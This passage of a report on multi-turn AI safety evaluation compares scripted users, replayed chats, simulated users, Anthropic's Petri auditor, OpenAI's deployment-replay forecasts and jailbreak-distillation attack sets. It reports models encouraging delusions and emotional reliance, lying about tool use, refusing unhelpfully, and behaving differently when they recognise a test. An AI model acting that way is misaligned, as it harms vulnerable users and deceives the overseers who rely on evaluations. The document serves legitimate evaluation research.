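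The attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 55%. Even that range assumes the conversations are independent, although the three models faced the same five goals. The results for individual models are much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five conversations and the other two models in one each, but two failures in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Fifteen conversations are enough to show that each of these models can fail and to expose faults in the attacker, but not to rank the models.

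## How are conversations without an attacker tested?

An attacker wants a particular harmful reply, so a tester can plan messages that lead towards it. A person who is in distress, losing touch with reality or growing dependent on a chatbot usually has no such aim. Their next message depends on the chatbot's last reply, and the chatbot's replies also build on its own earlier ones. Researchers have tried scripted users, replays of real chats and simulated users, but none of these fully reproduces a conversation between a model and a vulnerable person.

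### Why delusions are hard to script

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied how delusions develop in real chat logs. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated 390,447 messages, and a language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots' messages did so 28.6% of the time and the users' messages 15.3% of the time. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over the following turns. They estimated four kinds of influence:

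| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns of the affected speaker | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly, but most of the effect is gone after one turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later replies for longer, and it sends enough of them for the effects to build up. On average, the chatbot's effect on itself is the strongest of the four effects.

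These estimates don't prove that the chatbot's earlier replies caused the later ones. A long conversation about one strange theory would produce a run of delusional replies even if the chatbot were only responding to the subject each time. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations, but Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in people would be unethical. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with the language model on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional.

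If the estimates are roughly right, full replays and scripted users both leave out the chatbot's influence on the user, and full replays also leave out the tested model's influence on its own later replies. An adaptive test includes both influences, but the user's reactions come from a simulation instead of a person.

Conversation length is another obstacle. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes logs from 19 such users, with about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82. The shorter half of the conversations therefore contains less than a tenth of the messages. A test that stops after a dozen turns can't reproduce the long conversations that contain most of them.

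### A user who gets worse on schedule

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used a scripted user. A clinician wrote 16 cases of 12 turns each. In the first three turns the user is lonely, curious or anxious, and in the next three they voice their first delusional ideas. The beliefs harden in turns 7 to 9, and in the last three turns the user proposes acting on them. The cases form eight pairs. In one version of each pair the user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, and in the other they hide both behind ordinary-looking requests.

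Eight models went through each case once. GPT-4o mini scored their replies from the fourth turn onwards, giving 0 if the model challenged the delusion, 2 if it confirmed or elaborated on it, and 1 if it did neither. The average was 0.91, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. But the published average and standard deviation imply that the models challenged the delusion more often than they confirmed it. They challenged it in about 44% of replies, confirmed it in about a third, which is still alarming, and did neither in 22%.

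Models differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 0.26, GPT-5 0.42 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. Newer models have since replaced all three. Models suggested professional or social support in 37% of the turns where this was appropriate, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations.

In the script, the user's delusion grows whatever the model says. If a model gently questions the belief at turn 5, the user is more convinced at turn 7 anyway. The test therefore measures how a model responds to someone whose delusion is growing, but can't show whether the model made it grow. A user who ignores disagreement can be realistic because, as Mehta and colleagues note, directly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. But the scripted user ignores better responses too. Delusional ideas also appear quickly, from the fourth of 12 turns, whereas only 15.3% of users' messages in the real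 logs endorsed a delusion.

### Real conversations with more or less history

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead replays real conversations, using 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. As in SafeDialBench, the tested model answers each user message after the recorded history. GPT-5.1 checks the answers for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings for the user or failing to discourage self-harm.

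The researchers had chosen these stretches because they showed harmful behaviour, and a rerun shows how much this selection matters. GPT-4o had written 64% of the original replies. When it answered the same messages again, it behaved much better:

| Type of behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, answering again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
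| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

About half of the 71-point gap in delusional behaviour between the original replies and GPT-5.4's therefore appears when GPT-4o, an older model, answers again. The rerun isn't an exact repetition, since unknown models wrote 26% of the original replies and the users' chat apps may have added instructions or saved memories. Even so, GPT-4o's new answers are a much fairer baseline for judging GPT-5.4 than the original replies, because the conversations were chosen for the test on the basis of those replies.

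Moore and colleagues also varied how much earlier conversation the model received. With 350 more messages before the test began, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise may come from a change in the sample, since people who have already exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot may be harder to help. The researchers kept only cases with at least 350 earlier messages in the longer condition, but their description suggests that the baseline also included cases from shorter conversations.

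A separate analysis adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, to test whether models were just following the recorded chatbot's example. After the adjustment, an extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. They had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. So consistency pressure doesn't seem to explain all of the effect of a long history, although conversations also tend to get more personal as they get longer. Other researchers can't check the result directly, because Moore and colleagues couldn't reliably remove identifying details from the longer chats and didn't release them.

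The relational scores also come closest here to measuring growing dependence. Relational behaviours, which might encourage a person to become attached to a chatbot, appeared in 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies, 27.0% of the larger Claude Opus 4.7's and 53.4% of those from a version of Grok 4.20. A replay can count these behaviours but can't show attachment growing, because the user's messages are already fixed.

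### Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm

In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported results for the same three models in multi-turn scenarios and on real conversations that users had started with older Claude models and shared through a feedback button. Each tested model took over partway through the real conversations. The table gives the share of cases in which the model responded appropriately. The first row covers single messages that showed a clear risk.

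| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Continuing real conversations | 91% | 73% | 36% |

The models score almost the same on the single-message test, while both longer tests clearly rank them in the same order. Anthropic calls the real conversations the harder test. They were harder for Sonnet 4.5 and especially for Opus 4.1, which scored 20 points lower on them, but Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher on them.

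The last two rows differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison of live and recorded conversations. They cover different situations, and people who press a feedback button may have had unusually good or bad conversations. The multi-turn scenarios test whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much, while the real conversations test whether it can recover from an older model's mistakes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user's lines in the multi-turn scenarios were fixed or live. Opus 4.5 can sometimes detect that it didn't write the earlier replies, which may have affected its 91% result. To isolate the effect of the recorded history, Anthropic would have to have the same users start their conversations afresh with each model, then score the new and recorded conversations in the same way.

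Neither row shows Claude's failure rate in its app. Anthropic ran the tests without the app's system prompt, which contains guidance on sensitive conversations, and without the separate program that shows users a banner with crisis resources.

Anthropic also used both methods to test for sycophancy, and they gave very different impressions. In live conversations with another Claude model, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when the models continued real conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

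The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations that contained a sycophantic reply. Where the older model had behaved well, Opus 4.5 had nothing to correct. If only a fifth of the conversations needed a correction, 10% would mean that Opus 4.5 corrected half of those.

### One bad reply fails the conversation

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends live conversations for this kind of testing. According to Business Standard, one model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. If the tested model gives an inappropriate reply at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

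An inappropriate reply can be an unhelpful refusal as well as a harmful answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but Anthropic, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, says, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In *DelusionEval*, for example, Qwen3.5-9B was among the models least likely to show delusional behaviour, yet it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

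Failing a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply makes sense when that reply could contribute to a death. But as in the attack tests, more replies give a model more chances to fail. If each Opus 4.5 reply independently had the 98.6% chance of being appropriate measured in the single-message test, 87% of ten-reply conversations would contain no failures, close to the model's 86% score in the multi-turn scenarios. The same calculation gives 75% for Opus 4.1, which scored 56%. That model may well have got worse during conversations, but the scenarios could also have been harder than the single messages. Anthropic's 2025 post doesn't report how many replies each scenario had or whether one inappropriate reply failed the whole conversation.

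The rule works less well for dependence. A chatbot might be warm, available and agreeable for fifty replies while the user stops seeing friends, and a judge would not call any single reply inappropriate. To catch this, the judge needs criteria for the whole conversation, such as whether the chatbot ever encouraged the user to talk to someone else.

### Petri

Anthropic has also released a tool that lets other researchers run conversations of this kind. Petri is an open-source program in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. A test has five steps:

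1. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction.
2. The auditor uses it to write the user's side of a conversation.
3. A realism classifier, which is a language model with its own instructions, checks what the auditor has written. If it seems implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the tested model sees it.
4. The tested model replies, and the auditor decides how to continue.
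5. Judge models read the finished conversation and score it on several scales from 0 to 1, including one for sycophancy.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) introduced the realism classifier and 70 new seed instructions, for a total of 181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran every instruction once as auditor, producing 362 conversations per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged each conversation. Using models from several companies reduces the risk that one weak auditor or biased judge determines the result, although some Claude and GPT models still faced auditors and judges from their own family.

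Researchers can use Petri's scores to compare how sycophantic models are in these situations, but not to estimate how often a model is sycophantic in ordinary use. This is because, as Anthropic notes, the absolute scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behaviour. Many of the situations also have nothing to do with vulnerable users, such as those about collusion between AI agents.

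### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user can react to the tested model and still become more distressed on a preset schedule. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B plays a distressed user for 16 turns. The user also holds a delusional belief in one of the two conditions, which makes it possible to measure the delusion's added effect. Qwen's instructions set the user's level of distress for each phase of the conversation. The tested model's replies can influence what the user says, but good replies can't calm the user down as they might calm a person.

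Without such instructions, a simulated user may be too easy to help. Developers train chat models to be polite and cooperative, and they can stay that way when they play someone else. The trained attacker in *ADVERSA* began thanking its target after enough rounds. In a test about self-harm, a simulated user might gratefully accept a helpline number and promise to call, leaving the tested model nothing difficult to do. A real person might ignore the suggestion, get angry or stop writing for days.

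A simulated user may also explain its problem too clearly. The paired cases in *The Psychogenic Machine* suggest that this would make models look safer than they are, because models confirmed more delusions and enabled more harm when the user left things unsaid. In one pair, about a user at risk of social isolation, the eight models averaged 1.43 out of 2 for confirming the delusion when the user was open about it and 1.81 when the user was not. Six of the eight got the maximum score in the second version.

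*AI Psychosis* (2026) tries to make simulated users write more like real ones. GPT-5 receives examples of a particular Reddit user's writing, the conversation so far and the chatbot's latest message, then replies as that person in one to three sentences. This should help keep simulated users from writing too clearly, but a person's old posts may contain little about how they would react to a chatbot that doubts them.

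Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million research fund, calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to compare them with real use where they can. The estimates from Mehta and colleagues could be used for one such comparison. If a simulated user's delusions respond to the chatbot much more or much less than those of the 19 real users did, the simulated conversations will probably escalate at the wrong speed. This comparison would apply only to people like those 19, who had all been through severe episodes.

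The same guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test. *The Psychogenic Machine* has 16. *DelusionEval* has 589 histories, but they come from only 18 people, so its results may not generalize well to users whose delusions take another form.

### When the model recognises the test

A tested model may work out that the user isn't real, even when it has written its whole side of the conversation. Anthropic found in its 2026 Risk Report that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. According to the Risk Report, models may do this more consistently than researchers believe, and the methods for measuring it are imperfect.

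The changes in Petri 2.0 were meant to make such recognition rarer. Researchers used Petri to test ten models with and without the changes and counted how often each model said it was being tested. For Claude models, rewriting the seed instructions lowered this rate by a median of 21.7%, the realism classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction could take the rate from 60% to 32% or from 6% to 3%. The rates count only what models say. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition fell too but has no firm evidence of how much.

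Greater realism also changed what some of the tests measured. To make the tests less suspicious, the researchers surrounded opportunities for bad behaviour with everyday material and moved them later in the conversation. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the researchers found from the transcripts that some had missed the opportunity. A lower score in the more realistic version can therefore mean that the model never noticed it had a choice to make.

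A model can behave worse when it knows it is being tested, although people usually worry that it will behave better. After cybersecurity incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation and ran two other models in it. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world because the models were right about the simulation. In a conversation about suicide, a model that suspects a simulation might reply more carefully than usual, or treat the user's distress as fiction and play along.

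## How can a test be both realistic and repeatable?

Testers can get some of the realism of an adaptive test and some of the repeatability of a full replay by running a live conversation first and then holding part of it constant. Four designs do this, and each leaves a different error.

### Freezing each model's own history

1. The tester holds the conversation live with each tested model, up to the last user line.
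2. The tester saves everything the model received, including the system prompt, tool results and any reasoning blocks.
3. To repeat the test, the tester sends the saved conversation back to the same model and scores its new last reply.

In a five-exchange test with 200 cases and ten models, the live stage takes 8,000 replies, or four per case from each model. Each rerun then takes 2,000, the same as an ordinary full replay, while running the whole test live again would take 10,000. However, a new version of a model, such as one with a fault fixed, needs new histories, because the old version's conversations are not its own.

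Reruns of this kind are very stable, as the control in *TurnFlow* showed, but only the last reply can vary. Suppose a model gives a hint in 30% of its riddle conversations and reveals the answer only after a hint. A single frozen history either contains the hint or doesn't, so the case looks dangerous or safe in every rerun, depending on the first run. Freezing five or ten histories per case reduces this error but requires running the live stage five or ten times.

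Each model also receives different text, so one may have had an easier conversation than another. Making the user more consistent reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues found that a language model playing the user freely could drift away from the scenario or reveal facts too early, so *TurnFlow* uses fixed rules to choose the user's next move. The scenarios themselves can still be faulty. When people audited 100 of them, only 87 met all three criteria: a plausible conversation, a challenge that followed from it, and valid scoring.

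### Branching many endings from one history

A tester can save one of the model's own conversations and continue it in many ways, instead of repeating the same last line. In the riddle test, one ending might ask politely for the answer and another might falsely claim that the user has made three guesses. In a third, the user really makes the remaining guesses, so the model should give the answer. If twenty five-exchange conversations share their first four exchanges, they take 24 model replies, compared with 100 if each is run separately.

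The ending in which the model should help is easy to leave out, but it shows whether a model is being careful or just refusing everything. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday safety with images, includes a similar comparison. It changes one fact in an earlier user message in each of 60 conversations, keeping the final request and the earlier assistant replies the same. In one case, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high.

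Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the risk was present and 73.3% when it was absent. GPT-6 Sol did so in 17.2% and 85.0%. Both models clearly used the earlier fact, but Opus 5.5 didn't support the plan in more than a quarter of the safe versions. Some of those replies may have been reasonable requests for more information. Opus 5.5 also judged the replies, including its own. The earlier replies in half of the pairs were neutral acknowledgements, so these results don't show how the models would have behaved after their own replies.

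Many endings can also make a test look larger than it is, because replies to the same history tend to succeed or fail together. If *m* replies share each history and their verdicts have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent replies is:

Total replies ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

If a test samples 20 replies to each of ten histories, and replies to the same history have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 replies provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues account for this correlation among 1,440 branches from 237 conversations. They average the branches within each conversation, then resample whole conversations to calculate uncertainty. They keep the later user lines as recorded, so the results leave out how a user would have reacted to the changed reply.

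### Replaying real users' conversations

In both previous designs, a tester writes the user's side. A developer with a deployed model can use real conversations instead. OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll reported on this approach in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the researchers could predict whether a behaviour would become far more common after a release. OpenAI then tried the method before releasing GPT-5.4.

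In a larger follow-up, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
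5. After release, measure the same behaviours in the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The random draw avoids the selection that made old replies look so bad in *DelusionEval*. But the sample includes only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and it leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models.

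The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, after release | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
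| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was close even though the rate had more than tripled. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and the researchers would have done better to assume that the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2.

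The replay forecast was better than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but no better on average under the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, although a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

Replay was more clearly useful for predicting the direction of a change. Over three releases, it was right in 20 of 27 comparisons about disallowed content, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right in 16. Among the 13 larger changes, replay was right in 12 and the usual test in 7. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used here weren't made entirely before release, because Williams and colleagues improved their method afterwards, but they finalized the forecasts before looking at the results.

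### What the older model's turns did to the forecast

A forecast could be wrong because the test used conversations from an older model, GPT-5.2, or because the test differed from real use in some other way. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. If GPT-5.4 misbehaved at a different rate in these new replies than it had in deployment, GPT-5.2's conversations could not be the cause. The researchers then compared GPT-5.4's replies after its own conversations with its replies after GPT-5.2's.

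Most of the largest errors came from the test environment, such as differences in how the researchers ran the model and its tools. Without those differences, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment error and the remaining error sometimes partly cancelled, so a close forecast doesn't prove that both were small.

This result supports replaying ordinary chats, though a 2.5-fold error could still matter for a serious harm. It probably doesn't extend to attacks. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and many ordinary requests depend little on the previous reply, but in a gradual attack the user's next step may be possible only because of what the model has just revealed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the users and their requests also changed between the two deployments.

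The researchers regenerate only one reply, so they can't observe how it would have changed the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, regenerating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Later turns might matter for behaviours such as encouraging emotional reliance, where the forecast was too low by a factor of three, but an error in the test environment could also explain the low forecast.

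Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from traditional evaluations. However, the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, and GPT-5.2 also wrote the new replies, so the result doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one wrote the earlier replies.

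### Cost and limits of real conversations

Each case needs just one new reply and one judgement, but finding a rare failure takes a great many cases. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers still need deliberate attacks to find those.

Tools make the replay harder, because a new model may open files or run commands that the old one didn't. Letting it act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a third model picked the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator was given the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The original conversation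 helps less when the new model takes a different path. OpenAI has since used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

Outside researchers can't get these private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they are a weak test of long histories. The errors were also about 37 times larger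 for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents than for the others.

### Renewing a fixed set of attacks

Real conversations contain few skilled attacks, so testers can generate them by running attack programs against a few models. They can then keep the attacks that work best and give the same set to every new model. When models have learned to resist the set, the testers build another.

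*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. The researchers started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used existing attack programs to turn them into many candidate prompts, which they tested on four small "development models" from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Their simplest selection rule ranks each prompt by how many of the four models it jailbreaks. Another picks the best prompt for each request in turn, so that a few easy requests can't fill the set. A third combines the two. Each finished set has 500 prompts.

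The table shows how often the prompts then worked on models that had played no part in the selection:

| Selection rule | Single-turn set | Multi-turn set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Best prompt for each request | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Combination | 80.3% | 78.1% |

The attacks transferred well, and selection alone raised the multi-turn rate by 32 points. The 78.1% figure is the success rate of prompts chosen because they had already worked on other models, so it doesn't estimate how often the models fail under attack in general. A set chosen for breaking all four development models may also miss weaknesses that only one new model has.

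The multi-turn set is a full replay, since it includes the development models' replies as well as the attacker's lines. Zhang and colleagues checked whether attacks worked better on the model that had written the replies. With one attack method, moving the conversations between the four development models made no notable difference. That is reassuring about transfer between small models, but they didn't compare the replays with live conversations. Even if the attacks transfer equally well to every model, their success rate in replays could differ from their success rate in live use.

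A renewed set should also rank models much as the old one did. When the researchers rebuilt their single-turn set without any of its original prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models changed order. Absolute rates may still change between editions, so testers should run a few older models on every new edition. Otherwise, they can't tell whether models have improved or the attacks have become easier to resist.

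Comparisons on a fixed set of attacks can be unfair to the models used to find those attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts generated by attacker models instructed to break OpenAI's past models. OpenAI notes that it expects older models to do worse on the set for this reason. The gap between them and Astra therefore exaggerates Astra's improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so they at least test whether Astra learned to resist more than one attacker's style of attack.

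Generating attacks takes most of the resources needed to renew a test set. After that, testing each model takes only 500 replies, and every tester can use the same prompts. The remaining sources of error are the recorded replies, the selection of attacks, and the time between editions, when the attacks can't adapt to new models.

### A paired experiment

None of these designs directly measures how much a replay distorts an attack success rate. A paired experiment could do so by testing the same goals twice and changing only the source of the history:

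1. Write a final request for each goal that makes sense without the earlier conversation.
2. In the interactive version, have a tester talk to the tested model for a fixed number of turns, then send the final request.
3. For the replay version, have the same tester talk to another model for the same number of turns. Keep every recording, including those full of refusals, and give it to the tested model with the same final request.
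4. Allow the same number of tries in both versions. Use the same judge, and show it only the final request and reply, so that it can't tell which version it is scoring.

Fixing the final request takes away some of the tester's freedom to adapt, but otherwise the history and the request would both change. Suppose that the experiment has 200 goals and gives these results:

| | Fails in interaction | Passes in interaction | Total |
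|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in replay | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Passes in replay | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The failure rate is 30% in replay and 40% in interaction, so replay understates it by 10 percentage points. Only the 50 goals with different verdicts contribute to this gap:

Gap = (35 − 15) ÷ 200 = 10 points

Standard error = √[35 + 15 − (35 − 15)² ÷ 200] ÷ 200 ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 17 points. If the two versions were equally likely to produce a failure, a split as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 200 would give a wider interval, from about 1 to 19 points, because it does not account for some goals being harder than others in both versions.

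The 10-point gap also doesn't show that a quarter of the individual verdicts, 50 in all, changed. Some would have changed anyway, since a model doesn't always give the same reply. Running the interactive version twice would show how many. If those two runs disagreed on 40 goals, most of the 50 changes could be due to chance, but chance alone would still be unlikely to make so many more verdicts change in one direction than the other.

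A scripted-user version that replays the recorded user lines could help explain the gap. If the failure rate rose from 30% to 38%, most of the gap would appear before the user had reacted to anything. If it stayed near 30%, the user's reactions would be the more likely cause.

These results would apply only to one tester, one recorded model and one tested model. A more compliant recorded model could reverse the gap, so the experiment needs at least two recorded models. It also needs many more goals to detect small differences. If the gap and the share of changed verdicts stayed the same, an interval of plus or minus 3 points would require about 1,000 goals.

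The *TurnFlow* comparison comes close to this design, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment for safety failures.

### What to report

Even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret if its report leaves out how the testers counted. OpenAI's simulated-user tests for GPT-5.4, for example, score every reply and give the share of messages that are safe. A model that gave one unsafe reply in every 20-reply conversation would score 95% on this measure, but 0% if the testers counted conversations without an unsafe reply. A report on a multi-turn test should therefore state:

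- who wrote each user and assistant turn, and whether the tested model received its own earlier reasoning
- where any recordings came from, how the testers selected them, and how many they discarded
- how many turns and retries each goal allowed, and whether a retry started a new conversation
- whether the tester used rollback, and how many exchanges it deleted
- which judge scored the test, which replies it read, what counted as a failure, and how often it missed failures or flagged safe replies in a hand-checked sample
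- which model or people played the user, what instructions they had, and how often they refused or lost track of the goal
- how many goals, histories per goal and runs per history the test included, with an interval that groups replies to the same goal
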